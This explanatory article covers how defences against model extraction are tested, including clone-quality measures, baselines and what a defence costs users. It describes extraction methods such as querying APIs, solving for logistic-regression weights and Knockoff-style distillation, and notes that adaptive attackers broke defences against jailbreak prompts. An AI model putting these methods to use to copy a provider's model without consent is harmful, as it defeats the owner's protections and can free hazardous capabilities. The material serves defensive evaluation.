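# Testing defences against model extraction with simulated attacks: how clone quality is measured and how the results can mislead

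## What is a simulated extraction attack, and what does it tell a defender?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model without being able to see inside it. Customers use most commercial models through an interface (an API), sending an input, such as a photograph or a question, and getting back an output, such as a label or a paragraph of text. The company keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on its own servers. But an outsider who collects enough outputs can use them to train another model to produce similar ones.

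In a simulated extraction attack, a defender or researcher carries out the same procedure to test whether a protection works. They train the model that a copyist would train and measure how good it is. The original is called the target model ("victim" or "teacher" in some papers), and the copy is called the surrogate, or clone ("substitute" or "student").

### Copying a model from its answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide the attack into three phases. The attacker writes or gathers prompts, sends them to the target and records the responses, and then trains a surrogate on the recorded pairs. Suppose the attacker has a thousand mathematics questions. For each question xᵢ the target M returns a worked answer M(xᵢ). The attacker takes a smaller model that anyone may download and adjusts its weights until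 its own answers come close to the recorded ones. Formally, the attacker looks for

M′ = argmin Σᵢ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)),

where the minimum runs over all the models the attacker could train and L measures the discrepancy between two outputs. The correct answer to the question appears nowhere in this formula. If the target makes a mistake, the surrogate learns the mistake, so a clone can be good in two different senses: it can solve the target's tasks, or it can match the target's outputs, errors included.

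An attacker who extracts a model still has to train the copy, but the target labels the training data for the price of the queries. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) points out that this labelling is usually one of the expensive steps in machine learning. The paper separates two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the interface and needs a copy that performs well. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants to study the target itself, perhaps in order to attack it later, so the copy has to behave as the target does.

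### From exact parameters to working copies

The early research dealt with much simpler models, and with a more literal kind of copying. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services that let customers train a model on their own data and then query it. These services returned a confidence value along with each predicted label. For a logistic regression, a basic two-class model, the confidence p for an input x with d features is

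p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w holds d weights and β is a constant. Rearranged, this reads ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs can therefore, with high probability, solve for the whole model. There is no training at all, only algebra.

Copying a model of this general kind on Amazon's service took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. Decision trees can't be copied by solving equations, so Tramèr and colleagues wrote search procedures for them. The one that needs fewer queries works down from the root, layer by layer, and took 1,150 queries to recover a 26-leaf tree from the company BigML. Both copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. These early attacks were simulated too, because the researchers had trained the targets in their own accounts as stand-ins for other people's models.

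Exact recovery quickly gets harder as models grow. Jagielski and Papernot describe a method for small neural networks with two layers. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that along any straight line through its input space, the output has a constant slope until one of the network's internal units switches on or off. By finding a point where the slope changes and comparing the slopes on either side, the attacker can work out the weights that feed that unit. For language models with billions of parameters, Zhao and colleagues call complete recovery impractical, though an attacker may still recover parts of a model.

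Training on the target's answers can't produce an exact copy either. Jagielski and Papernot considered an attacker who knew everything about how the owner trained the target, including the exact data. They ran the owner's training procedure twice and got two different networks, because of random starting weights, the random order of the data and small irregularities in how graphics chips compute. So a surrogate is always a behavioural copy, and its quality can vary.

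*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed that an attacker can copy an image classifier's behaviour without knowing its architecture, its training images, or what its output classes mean. The attacker sends the classifier more or less arbitrary images, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a "knockoff" on the pairs. This worked even when the query images came from a different distribution than the classifier's training data, and when the knockoff had a different architecture. A reasonable copy of an image-analysis API cost as little as $30. When Orekondy and colleagues tried the 2016 approach on these larger models, it did no better than chance.

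*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that the attacker in *Knockoff Nets* had a large advantage, because the interface always returned the complete list of class probabilities. Knockoff Nets and attacks modelled on the work of Tramèr and colleagues are still used as test attacks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, runs one of each.

None of this training is illicit in itself. Knowledge distillation, a standard technique for compressing models, also trains a small student on the outputs of a large teacher. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) observe in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that the student's developer usually has full access to the teacher and its original training data. Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as the special case of their attack in which the attacker knows all of this. Extraction differs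 in that the owner has not agreed to it and the copyist has to work through the interface. It is hard for the defender to recognise, because a paying customer and a copyist both send requests and keep the answers, and the training takes place on a machine that the provider never sees.

### Four families of protection

The oldest countermeasure is to return less information. When Tramèr and colleagues tested their own attacks on an interface that gave only the predicted label, without confidence values, they could no longer copy the model by solving equations and had to train a surrogate instead. For models with several classes, they still reached more than 99.9% agreement with the target, but needed about a hundred times as many queries. Rounding the confidence values to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than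 one using labels alone. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many language model providers now restrict access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and that OpenAI shows users only a summary of the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

Output-perturbing defences change a model's answers so that they stay useful to readers but make worse training data. Libon and colleagues use antidistillation sampling (ADS) as their example. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of weighted options. ADS shifts the weights towards options expected to harm a surrogate that trains on the text, and estimates that harm using a small stand-in surrogate that the defender controls. A strength setting controls how far the weights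 move. At zero, the model writes as usual. As the setting rises, the answers also get worse for legitimate users, and this decline is the defence's utility loss.

Query detection monitors requests without changing the model's answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying language models that grade other models' work, describes one such detector, PRADA. For each client, PRADA measures the distance between every new query and the earlier queries that received the same label. For ordinary users, these distances should follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Synthetic or systematically chosen queries distort this distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distortion is large enough.

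The remaining family marks the outputs. A watermark is a statistical signal in the target's answers that a surrogate should pick up in training, so that the owner can later test a suspicious model for it. The limitation is one of timing: as *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes, by the time anyone detects the watermark the surrogate already exists. Marking can support a claim of ownership but does not stop the copying. (Rate limits, monitoring for coordinated accounts and enforcement of the terms of service surround all four families, without touching any individual answer.)

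These protections have different aims, so they need different measurements. Returning less and perturbing outputs should make the clone worse or more expensive to make, so a test of either should measure the clone's quality. A test of a detector should measure how well it tells copyists from customers. A watermark can work well without making the clone any less capable, so the test is whether the owner can recognise the clone afterwards. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran ten defences against several extraction methods and refused to combine the results into a single score because the defences have different aims.

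### The two-arm experiment

To find out whether a defence makes clones worse, one needs two of them. The tester fixes an attacker: a list of queries, a model to start from, and a training procedure. In the clean arm the target answers the queries with the defence off. In the protected arm it answers the same queries with the defence on. The tester then trains a fresh surrogate on each set of answers, in the same way, and gives both surrogates the same held-out test. If Q stands for whatever measure of clone quality the tester has chosen, the effect of the defence is

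Δ = Q(surrogate from clean answers) − Q(surrogate from protected answers).

As a hypothetical example, if the clean surrogate solves 60% of the test problems and the protected one solves 45%, the defence has lowered this attacker's score by 15 percentage points.

Each control is meant to rule out another explanation for the gap. A smaller set of answers in the protected arm would weaken that surrogate even if the defence did nothing. A surrogate already trained on clean answers would retain what it had learned in the protected arm, which would hide the defence's effect. Test questions that overlapped with the queries would let a surrogate score well by memorising answers.

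Liu and colleagues compared output-perturbing defences this way, using 1,000 queries, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family as the target, and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the starting point for the surrogates. They write that, with queries and training held fixed, any difference in performance is attributable to the modified responses. That seems slightly too strong, because Jagielski and Papernot repeated a training run on identical data and got two different networks. Two surrogates can therefore differ slightly by chance, and the tester can't interpret a small Δ without training several surrogates in each arm and measuring how much their results vary. Fixing the queries is also a simplification when the attacker bases follow-up questions on earlier answers, because altered answers would then lead to different questions.

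Still, the design isolates the defence far better than comparing numbers from separate papers with different targets, data and budgets. Using it, Liu and colleagues found that ADS clearly weakened the surrogates of one attack, QEDKS, which expands a few starting questions through templates and follow-ups. ADS had little effect on SeqKD, which trains on the target's answers to a fixed list of prompts, or on SODA, which pairs the target's answers with the surrogate's own and trains the surrogate to prefer the target's. DOGe, a defence that retrains the target so that its outputs make poor training data, gave similarly mixed results. Trace Rewriting, which edits the reasoning after the model has produced it, lowered clone quality more consistently, but modestly.

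A tester who had run only QEDKS would have reported that ADS works, while one who had run only SeqKD would have reported that it has almost no effect, and each report would have been correct for the attacker simulated.

Δ measures the defence's effect on one attacker. A model's owner wants to know how good a clone the best possible attacker could build despite the defence, which is a maximum over all the ways of choosing queries, cleaning the answers and training on them. A simulated attack gives one value from that range, so the maximum is at least that high. One good clone built from protected answers therefore proves that the defence can fail, but a poor clone may be the result of either the defence or a clumsy attempt. No number of poor clones can guarantee that the defence will stop every attacker, although failures by strong and varied attackers are stronger evidence than failures by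 weak ones.

Libon and colleagues argue that a defence is meaningful only relative to a concrete attacker. Earlier work in three fields supports them. Researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that fool a classifier), against the imitation of artists' styles, and against prompts that talk language models out of their safety rules. In all three fields, the defences passed tests against fixed attackers, but stronger attackers later adapted to them and broke them. Tests of defences that perturb a model's outputs have mostly used an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the unaltered answers. This attacker is easy to simulate, but there is little reason to expect a determined copyist to be so passive.

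Jagielski and Papernot suspect that some kinds of extraction may be impossible to prevent if the copyist can make enough queries and gets accurate answers. If so, a defence can realistically aim only to raise the copyist's costs, and a simulated attack can measure by how much, for a copyist with stated resources. Libon and colleagues worry that this qualification gets lost as the result passes from the paper to the lawyers and policymakers who rely on it, so that "this attacker got a poor clone" becomes "the model is protected".

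## How is the quality of a clone measured?

The two-arm experiment needs a number Q for the quality of each surrogate, and the verdict on a defence can depend on which number the tester picks. Oliynyk and colleagues, who reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, describe three common choices. Let f be the target and f̂ the surrogate, and take N test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

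task accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

transferability = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)].

Task accuracy compares the surrogate's answers with the correct ones, so the tester needs labelled test data. Fidelity compares them with the target's answers, even when those are wrong, so it needs no labels. In the third formula, xᵢ′ is an adversarial example, meaning xᵢ altered slightly so that the surrogate's answer changes. Transferability is the share of these adversarial examples that also change the target's answer.

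Oliynyk and colleagues consider the first two measures comparable across attacks if everyone uses the same test data. There is no standard way to measure transferability. The score depends on how the attacker constructs the changes to the inputs and how large those changes may be. Across twelve papers that reported the size limit, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 1). Larger changes fool a model more easily, so a high score may reflect the size of the changes more than the quality of the copy.

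### Which measure fits which worry

The research paper behind Jagielski and Papernot's article sorts attackers by what they are trying to achieve. For Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, the hardest realistic goal is functional equivalence, where f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x. A less ambitious attacker picks some distribution of inputs and tries to maximise the probability that the two models agree on it. This is fidelity extraction. The easiest goal is task accuracy, because the surrogate doesn't have to reproduce the target's mistakes. (Recovering the exact weights isn't on the list. In a common type of network, one can double everything that feeds into a unit and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing any output, so no query can reveal which version the owner has.)

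Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the target is wrong, and in one benchmark of six attacks the two measures even produced different rankings.

If the motive is theft, the owner should look at task accuracy. Customers of a rival product don't care whether it makes the same mistakes as the original, and a surrogate that corrects some of them is a better product even though its fidelity is lower.

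If the clone is meant to help prepare a later attack, the owner should measure fidelity on the inputs that the attacker plans to use. Jagielski and colleagues give two examples. An attacker who wants to craft adversarial examples needs the clone to agree with the target on slightly altered inputs, and transferability directly measures success at this. An attacker who wants to find out whether a particular record was in the training data needs agreement on ordinary data, including outliers, and benefits if the clone also reproduces the target's confidence, which label agreement does not measure.

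Neither motive covers the risk that a clone will give expert help in a hazardous field to people whom the original would turn away. The natural measure of this risk is the clone's accuracy on tasks in that field, and the tester should judge it against the level at which the help becomes dangerous, regardless of the target's score. Fidelity could mislead here, because a perfectly faithful clone of a model that refuses dangerous requests would refuse them too. A clone that answers them would be more worrying despite its lower fidelity.

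### The floor under fidelity

A fidelity of 82% can be barely above the minimum guaranteed by the two models' accuracy. Suppose two image classifiers are each 90% accurate. Each is wrong on 10% of the images, so together they make errors on at most 20% of them. On the rest, both give the correct label and therefore agree. Their fidelity is at least 80%, even if neither was trained to copy the other. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the general rule that two models with error rate ε disagree on between 0 and 2ε of the inputs.

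Now suppose that the two classifiers make their errors independently. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images. Both are wrong on 1%, and if their wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they agree on about a ninth of those images, which adds 0.1%. They would therefore agree on about 81.1% of all images. A fidelity of 82% is less than a percentage point higher, and on a modest test set sampling error alone could produce that difference.

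For accuracies a and b and k classes, the chance level is

F₀ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use this correction to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA, is κ = (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀), which is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. The 82% in the example gives a κ of about 0.05.

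CAPA can also use the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, but this version is less suitable for testing clones. It treats each model as if it drew its answer at random from those probabilities, so even an exact copy scores below 1 when the target splits its probability between options. Using only each model's top answer avoids this problem.

The agreement expected by chance rises with accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on human and machine vision, calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items.

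Errors are also not independent, because some images are hard for every classifier. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) builds on a finding by Nakkiran and Bansal that two networks of the same architecture, trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Two such networks with 90% accuracy would agree on about 90% of the images without any copying. This pattern has been observed but is not guaranteed. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) show that the theory offered to explain it relies on the networks' confidence matching how often they are right, and that this match can deteriorate as disagreement grows.

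Jagielski and colleagues' largest experiment shows that an attacker can reach high fidelity without access to the target. The target was trained on a billion Instagram images. A network trained only on the public labels of ImageNet, a standard image collection, reached 95.11% fidelity by a lenient measure based on each model's five most likely labels. The same network trained on the target's answers reached 96.24%. Access to the target therefore added about one percentage point, but anyone who saw only the second figure would think that the attacker had copied nearly everything.

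Agreement between a clone and its target also has a practical ceiling. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, the same researchers repeatedly trained surrogates on one set of the target's answers. The surrogates agreed with one another on 93.4% of the test images, at a base accuracy of about 90%. If unrelated networks agreed on 90% of images here too, the best copy this kind of training can produce would score only three or four percentage points above a network that had copied nothing.

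### Agreement on the target's mistakes

Fidelity and accuracy can differ only on inputs that the target gets wrong, because on all other inputs the target's answer is the correct one. The gap between them therefore cannot exceed the target's error rate. In two of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the targets were 97.36% and 95.75% accurate, and fidelity stayed within one percentage point of accuracy for every training method and number of queries they tried. When the target is this accurate, measuring fidelity on ordinary test data adds little to measuring accuracy.

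Most of the remaining information about a clone's quality comes from the target's mistakes. Two classifiers may both label a picture of a shoe "shoe" because that is the correct label, but correctness can't explain why both would label it "handbag".

In the ten-class example, let w be the share of images that both classifiers get wrong, and s the share on which they give the same wrong label. Both are right on 80% + w of the images, so fidelity is 80% + w + s. Since s can't be larger than w, a fidelity of 82% means that s is at most 1%, so the surrogate has reproduced at most a tenth of the target's mistakes. It would reproduce about 1% of them if the two classifiers' errors were independent, and all of them if it were an exact copy. The share of mistakes reproduced therefore runs from about 1% to 100%, while fidelity runs only from about 81% to 100%.

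Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Queries, Representation & Detection* to build a test for stolen image classifiers. The owner finds an image that the target misclassifies, shows it to the suspect model, and flags the suspect as a copy if it gives the same wrong label. On two collections of stolen and innocent models, this test did about as well as the best published methods, which are much more complex, and on a third it did better. These results may overstate how good the simple test is, because Godinot and colleagues also conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks. But the arithmetic of the ten-class example also supports the test, since a random image separates the two classifiers 18% of the time and an image that the target misclassifies does so at least 90% of the time.

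When both models are wrong, it matters whether they give the same wrong answer. Error consistency, an older measure that Goel and colleagues set out to improve, counts any input on which both models fail as agreement, so two models that are always wrong get a perfect score even if their answers differ.

An attacker may have gained a lot even if the surrogate shares few mistakes with the target, because a surrogate with 90% accuracy may owe all of it to the target's correct answers and still make its own errors. Shared mistakes don't prove copying either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they would have chosen the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, but 97.5% of the pairs did so more often. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same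 base architecture, and for more accurate models. This affects extraction tests because testers often start the surrogate from a smaller model in the target's family, and the two may share many mistakes before the first query.

Faulty questions can have the same effect. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with three Claude models more often than chance would predict, although the excess was not statistically significant for one of the three. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and the paper lists flawed questions among the possible reasons.

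### Which inputs to test on

Fidelity is always a clone's agreement with its target on some set of inputs. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) defines it as average agreement over a chosen "reference set". Tramèr and colleagues had already measured disagreement on two such sets in 2016. Their test error uses data like the target's training data, and their uniform error uses points drawn evenly from the whole input space. For the models they studied, 10,000 random points gave stable estimates.

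Suppose a bank's decision tree has a separate branch for applicants under 21 with more than ten loans. If the test data contain no such person, a surrogate without this branch can still have a fidelity of 100%. Points drawn uniformly from the whole input space would include some of these unlikely applicants and show that the branch is missing. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) raise this problem in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. They prefer uniform sampling when someone claims to have recovered the target's full function.

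For small tables of data, the choice of evaluation data may hardly matter. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, measured fidelity on both test data and 3,000 uniformly sampled points. For copies of random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained on criminal-justice records with five features, every score on either set was between 0.98 and 1.00.

By contrast, the Fashion-MNIST surrogates that agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images agreed on only 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. Almost all random images are noise, and the training data probably do little to determine how a network should label noise. A defender worried about a rival product can ignore the 60.2% figure because no customer will send such images. For a defender worried about adversarial examples, the relevant figure is 67.1%, and 93.4% would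 greatly overstate how well the surrogate can stand in for the target.

Even uniform sampling can't establish functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks whose output is non-zero on only a tiny part of the input space. With 256 possible values per pixel, a network nine units wide can have a non-zero output on only about one input in 17 million, and a test on 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss it. Having both sets of weights doesn't solve the problem either. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

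For decision trees, it is possible to prove that a clone is equivalent to the original. Khouna and colleagues assume an interface that returns counterfactual explanations, meaning the nearest input that would have received a different decision. Their attack divides the input space into regions and asks for a counterfactual in each. It splits the region at the boundary the counterfactual reveals, or assigns the whole region a single label if there is no counterfactual. Once no region is left to split, the clone is equivalent by construction, so no test set is needed. Extracting forests of 5 to 100 trees took between 74 and 148 queries on average.

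### Scoring language models

Accuracy is easy to measure for language models when benchmark questions have definite answers, as in mathematics or multiple choice. Fidelity is harder to measure because language models usually generate text partly at random. The target seldom repeats its own answer word for word, so its exact agreement with a surrogate would be close to zero.

Testers can instead measure the text similarity between the surrogate's answer and the target's. BERTScore, a common measure, uses a pre-trained language model to turn each word of both answers into a vector that represents its meaning in context. It matches each word of the surrogate's answer to the most similar word in the target's and averages the similarities to get the precision, P. Matching in the other direction gives the recall, R, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R).

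Two answers that differ only in a date can have a very high BERTScore although one of them is wrong, while a correct proof by a different route scores lower. Unrelated sentences also score well above zero, so BERTScore, like fidelity, has a floor. The tester can estimate that floor by scoring an unrelated model's answers to the same prompts, and the ceiling by comparing two of the target's answers to the same prompt.

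Testers often use another language model to grade essays, advice and other open-ended output. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for the graded model's accuracy.

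This preference is a problem for clone tests because extraction makes the surrogate resemble the target. If the judge is the target or a close relative, a surrogate trained on clean answers may score higher just because it resembles the judge. A surrogate trained on protected answers may get a smaller boost, which would make the defence seem to have destroyed more ability than it did. Using a judge from an unrelated family reduces this risk, though Goel and colleagues found the preference across families too. Tasks with definite answers avoid the risk because they can be scored without a judge.

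Averages can also hide a defence's failure on a single task. Suppose that a surrogate trained on clean answers scores 80% on each of ten tasks, and that one trained on protected answers scores 50% on nine of them and 80% on the tenth. The protected surrogate averages 53%, so the defence appears to have lowered performance by 27 points, although it had no effect on the tenth task. If the tester pools the questions and the tenth task supplies only 50 out of 5,000, the protected surrogate scores 50.3% and the exception is barely visible. An owner worried about a general rival might accept that result. But if the tenth task is the hazardous one, the defence has failed at its purpose, and only a separate score for each task will show this.

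A surrogate can also score low because its answers are in the wrong format. Many benchmarks use a program that looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a letter on the last line, and marks anything else as wrong. A surrogate may reach the right answer but then keep generating text, or never state the answer in the required form. Suppose the program can read 98% of the clean surrogate's answers and 70% of the protected one's, and 60% of the readable answers are correct in both cases. The scores are then 59% and 42%. The whole 17-point gap comes from formatting, which an attacker could perhaps fix with a few well-formatted examples.

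Testers can catch this by reporting the share of unreadable answers and marking a sample of them by hand. Because they have the surrogate's weights, they can also measure the probability it assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, without having it write an answer. If the protected surrogate ranks the correct option first as often as the clean one does, the defence has probably damaged its ability to write readable answers more than its knowledge.

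## What should the clone of a defended model be compared with?

The clone of a defended model should be compared with the clone the same attacker would have produced with the defence off. If a clone trained on protected answers scores 75% on a test, the defence has achieved a lot if the attacker would otherwise have reached 95%, but nothing if the attacker would have reached 75% anyway. Oliynyk and colleagues advise researchers to report the target's accuracy next to the clone's. This helps, but it shows only how far the clone falls short of the original. A small starting model, too few questions or careless training would hold a clone back whether or not the answers were protected.

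The two-arm experiment controls for these causes. If U is the clean clone's score and D is the protected clone's score, the gap U − D doesn't measure how much the target helped the attacker in the first place. For that, the tester needs a no-target baseline, which is the best model this attacker could build with the same data, skill and money but without the target's answers. The attacker might train on published solutions, pay people to label the questions, or download a good model and use it unchanged. B is the baseline model's score.

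The attacker could also copy somebody else's model. Such a clone is technically a no-target result too, but its score should be reported separately because it depends on what other companies offer and how well they protect it, both of which can change at any time.

### The reference points in one experiment

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures to compare all of these. The attacker trains Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that Meta makes freely available, to solve mathematics problems. The target is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One of the defences, Product-of-Experts (PoE), combines the target's probabilities for each next word with those of a small stand-in student, so that the target avoids words to which it gives a much higher probability than the student does. Of the two problem sets, GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH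 contains harder competition problems.

| What the attacker trains on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model as downloaded) | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions with final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from one of three commercial models | 51.75–54.78% | 12.09–16.33% |
| Reasoning from the undefended target | about 57% | 15.17% |
| Reasoning from the target with PoE | about 39% | 9.00% |

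On GSM8K, PoE lowers the clone's score by about 18 points if the attacker keeps copying this target, but an attacker who switches to the best of the commercial models loses only about two. On MATH, the clone of the defended target scores lower than a model trained only on final answers, and the best clone of a commercial model, made from Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores slightly higher than the clone of the undefended target.

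Protecting the target can still be worthwhile when attackers have alternatives. If every provider left its model unprotected because the others were unprotected, those alternatives would never disappear. But a provider can't claim to have kept a capability from an attacker who can get a similar clone from another provider's model.

The low scores at the top of the table are probably not the best an attacker could do without copying another model. The 0.76% on school arithmetic may be partly because the raw model does not yet write its answers in the required form. An attacker could instead use the version of the same model that Meta has trained to follow instructions and also gives away, or train on the worked solutions that both benchmarks provide for their training problems. A fair B would be the better of those two scores.

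### When the target only supplies labels

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of a clone's accuracy comes from the target and how much from data the attacker already has. They gave a simulated attacker a random share of the target's training data. The attacker sent these items to the target and trained a clone on the answers.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the target was 95.54% accurate. An attacker with 10% of the training data got a clone with 79.21% accuracy, and an attacker with 50% got one with 92.09%. On MNLI, where a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the target scored 83.64% and the corresponding clones scored 77.85% and 81.94%.

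Shafran and colleagues got nearly the same results as these apparently successful thefts when they trained the same surrogates on the dataset's correct labels, without using the target. It made little difference whether the attacker received the target's full class probabilities, only its top label, or the true label. With 30% of the data, the surrogates trained on the target's answers did not learn any faster either. The target was acting as a labelling service, or what the paper calls a "labeling oracle". In terms of the reference points, U was close to B.

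The target helped attackers more when they had little data. In one experiment, attackers used the rest of their query budget on other data, such as pictures of house numbers. This improved the CIFAR-10 clone by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

A defence's measured effect can depend mostly on the data that the tester gives the attacker. One simple defence hides the class probabilities and returns only the top label. Against an attacker who had 1% of the training data and also sent random images, it lowered the clone's accuracy by almost 21 points, from 47.24% to 26.43%. When the attacker had 10% of the data, it lowered accuracy by only 1.25 points, from 82.56% to 81.31%.

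The two-arm experiment can also show a large effect when the defence gives no protection. Suppose a defence corrupts the target's labels so badly that an attacker with half the training data gets a clone with 70% accuracy instead of 92%. The effect is 22 points, but the attacker could pay for correct labels and get about 92% without the target. Oliynyk and colleagues consider attackers with strong knowledge of the target's data useful for worst-case tests of defences. That seems right, provided the tester also trains the baseline on the same data, because the data raise B as well as U.

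The target saves such an attacker money on labelling. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400 with commercial services. They calculate that an attacker who needs only 3,000 queries would break even at 80 cents per query, while one who relies on 20 million synthetic images would save money only if each query cost less than 0.012 cents. The 80-cent figure looks too high, because the paper also finds that true labels for those 3,000 images would produce about the same clone, and they would cost $120 at four cents each, the Amazon price that the paper quotes. The calculation would be very different for medical images, which need expert labels.

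These experiments used classifiers, whose answers contain little beyond the label. A clone can learn much more from a language model's reasoning, as the gap between 3.43% and more than 50% on GSM8K shows. For language models, testers therefore have to measure the baseline instead of assuming it will be close to U.

### The share of the gain that a defence removes

The three scores combine into one figure, the share of the attacker's gain that the defence removes:

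R = (U − D) / (U − B).

Suppose the baseline is 60%, the undefended clone scores 85% and the defended clone scores 75%. The target's answers added 25 points to the undefended clone's score, and the defence removed 10 of them, so R is 10/25, or 40%. If a stronger attacker uses the same protected answers to train a clone that scores 82%, R falls to 3/25, or 12%.

This second calculation assumes that the stronger attacker would still get 85% from clean answers. If it got 87% instead, R would be 5/27, or about 19%. The attacker's better method might also improve the baseline. All three scores should therefore come from the same attacker, doing its best in each case.

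Without the baseline, results are hard to interpret. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine configurations of defences that paraphrase the target's answers, replace some with wrong ones, or shorten them. The target was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the attacker trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 prompts. Jiang scored each defence by the ratio D/U on three benchmarks. Of the 27 ratios, 26 lay between 0.93 and 1.03, and Jiang concluded that most defences barely affect the clone.

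But Jiang deliberately chose a starting model that was already capable, and D/U will be close to 1 whenever B is close to U. With 5% of the answers replaced by wrong ones, the clone scored 66.6% on mathematics, compared with 67.8% for the undefended clone. D/U is therefore 0.98, whatever the starting model scored. But the defence would have removed about 4% of the clone's gain over the starting model if that model had scored 40%, and two thirds of the gain if it had scored 66%.

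The exception in Jiang's results was a defence that returns the final answer without the reasoning. It lowered the clone's mathematics score to 31.4%, which Jiang notes is substantially worse than the starting model's, so R is above 100%. An attacker would soon notice the drop on a few held-out questions, discard the collected answers and keep the starting model. A tester should therefore never count D as lower than B, which caps R at 100%.

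R also becomes unstable when training on the target's answers adds little to the clone's score. For PoE on MATH, R is 44% (6.17/14.16) with the downloaded model as the baseline and 157% (6.17/3.92) with the model trained on final answers. On GSM8K, where the reasoning added more than 50 points, the same change of baseline raises R only from about 32% to 34%. Testers should publish the three scores along with R. The scores themselves also matter when the concern is a hazardous skill. If a clone becomes dangerous at 70%, a defended clone that scores 75% is dangerous even though the defence removed 40% of the gain.

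### What the defence costs legitimate users

A provider could always bring R to 100% by returning nonsense to everyone. Shafran and colleagues came close to this in an experiment on how much copyists learn from off-topic queries. They built a version of the target that returned invented answers whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold made copying harder, but it also reduced the target's own accuracy on the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, from 95.5% to 91.4%, 84.1%, 60.4% and finally 2.3% at successive settings. The last two settings would make the model unsellable, and Shafran and colleagues don't propose this as a defence.

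Most defences have a strength setting of this kind, so a tester who reports a single pair of accuracies can choose the setting that makes a defence look best. A tester can instead run each defence at many strengths and plot the target's accuracy against the clone's, giving one curve per defence. At any given accuracy for users, the better defence is the one with the less accurate clone. The curves may cross, in which case the better defence depends on how accurate the target must be for users.

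Allouah and colleagues plotted such curves for PoE and antidistillation sampling (ADS), testing nine strengths of each on GSM8K, and compared the two where the target's accuracy was similar. At the setting in the table above, PoE lowered the target's accuracy from 87.2% to 81.6% and made answers take 1.64 times as long to generate.

Accuracy and speed don't measure whether a reader can follow the reasoning. In these experiments, an added prompt forced the target to state a final answer, so a response with a garbled explanation could still count as correct. One trace in the paper begins with a sensible sentence about a spaceship and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. Allouah and colleagues therefore had a language model grade how easily a reader could check each step, and it gave PoE better marks than ADS. A human who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their origin largely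 agreed with the grader.

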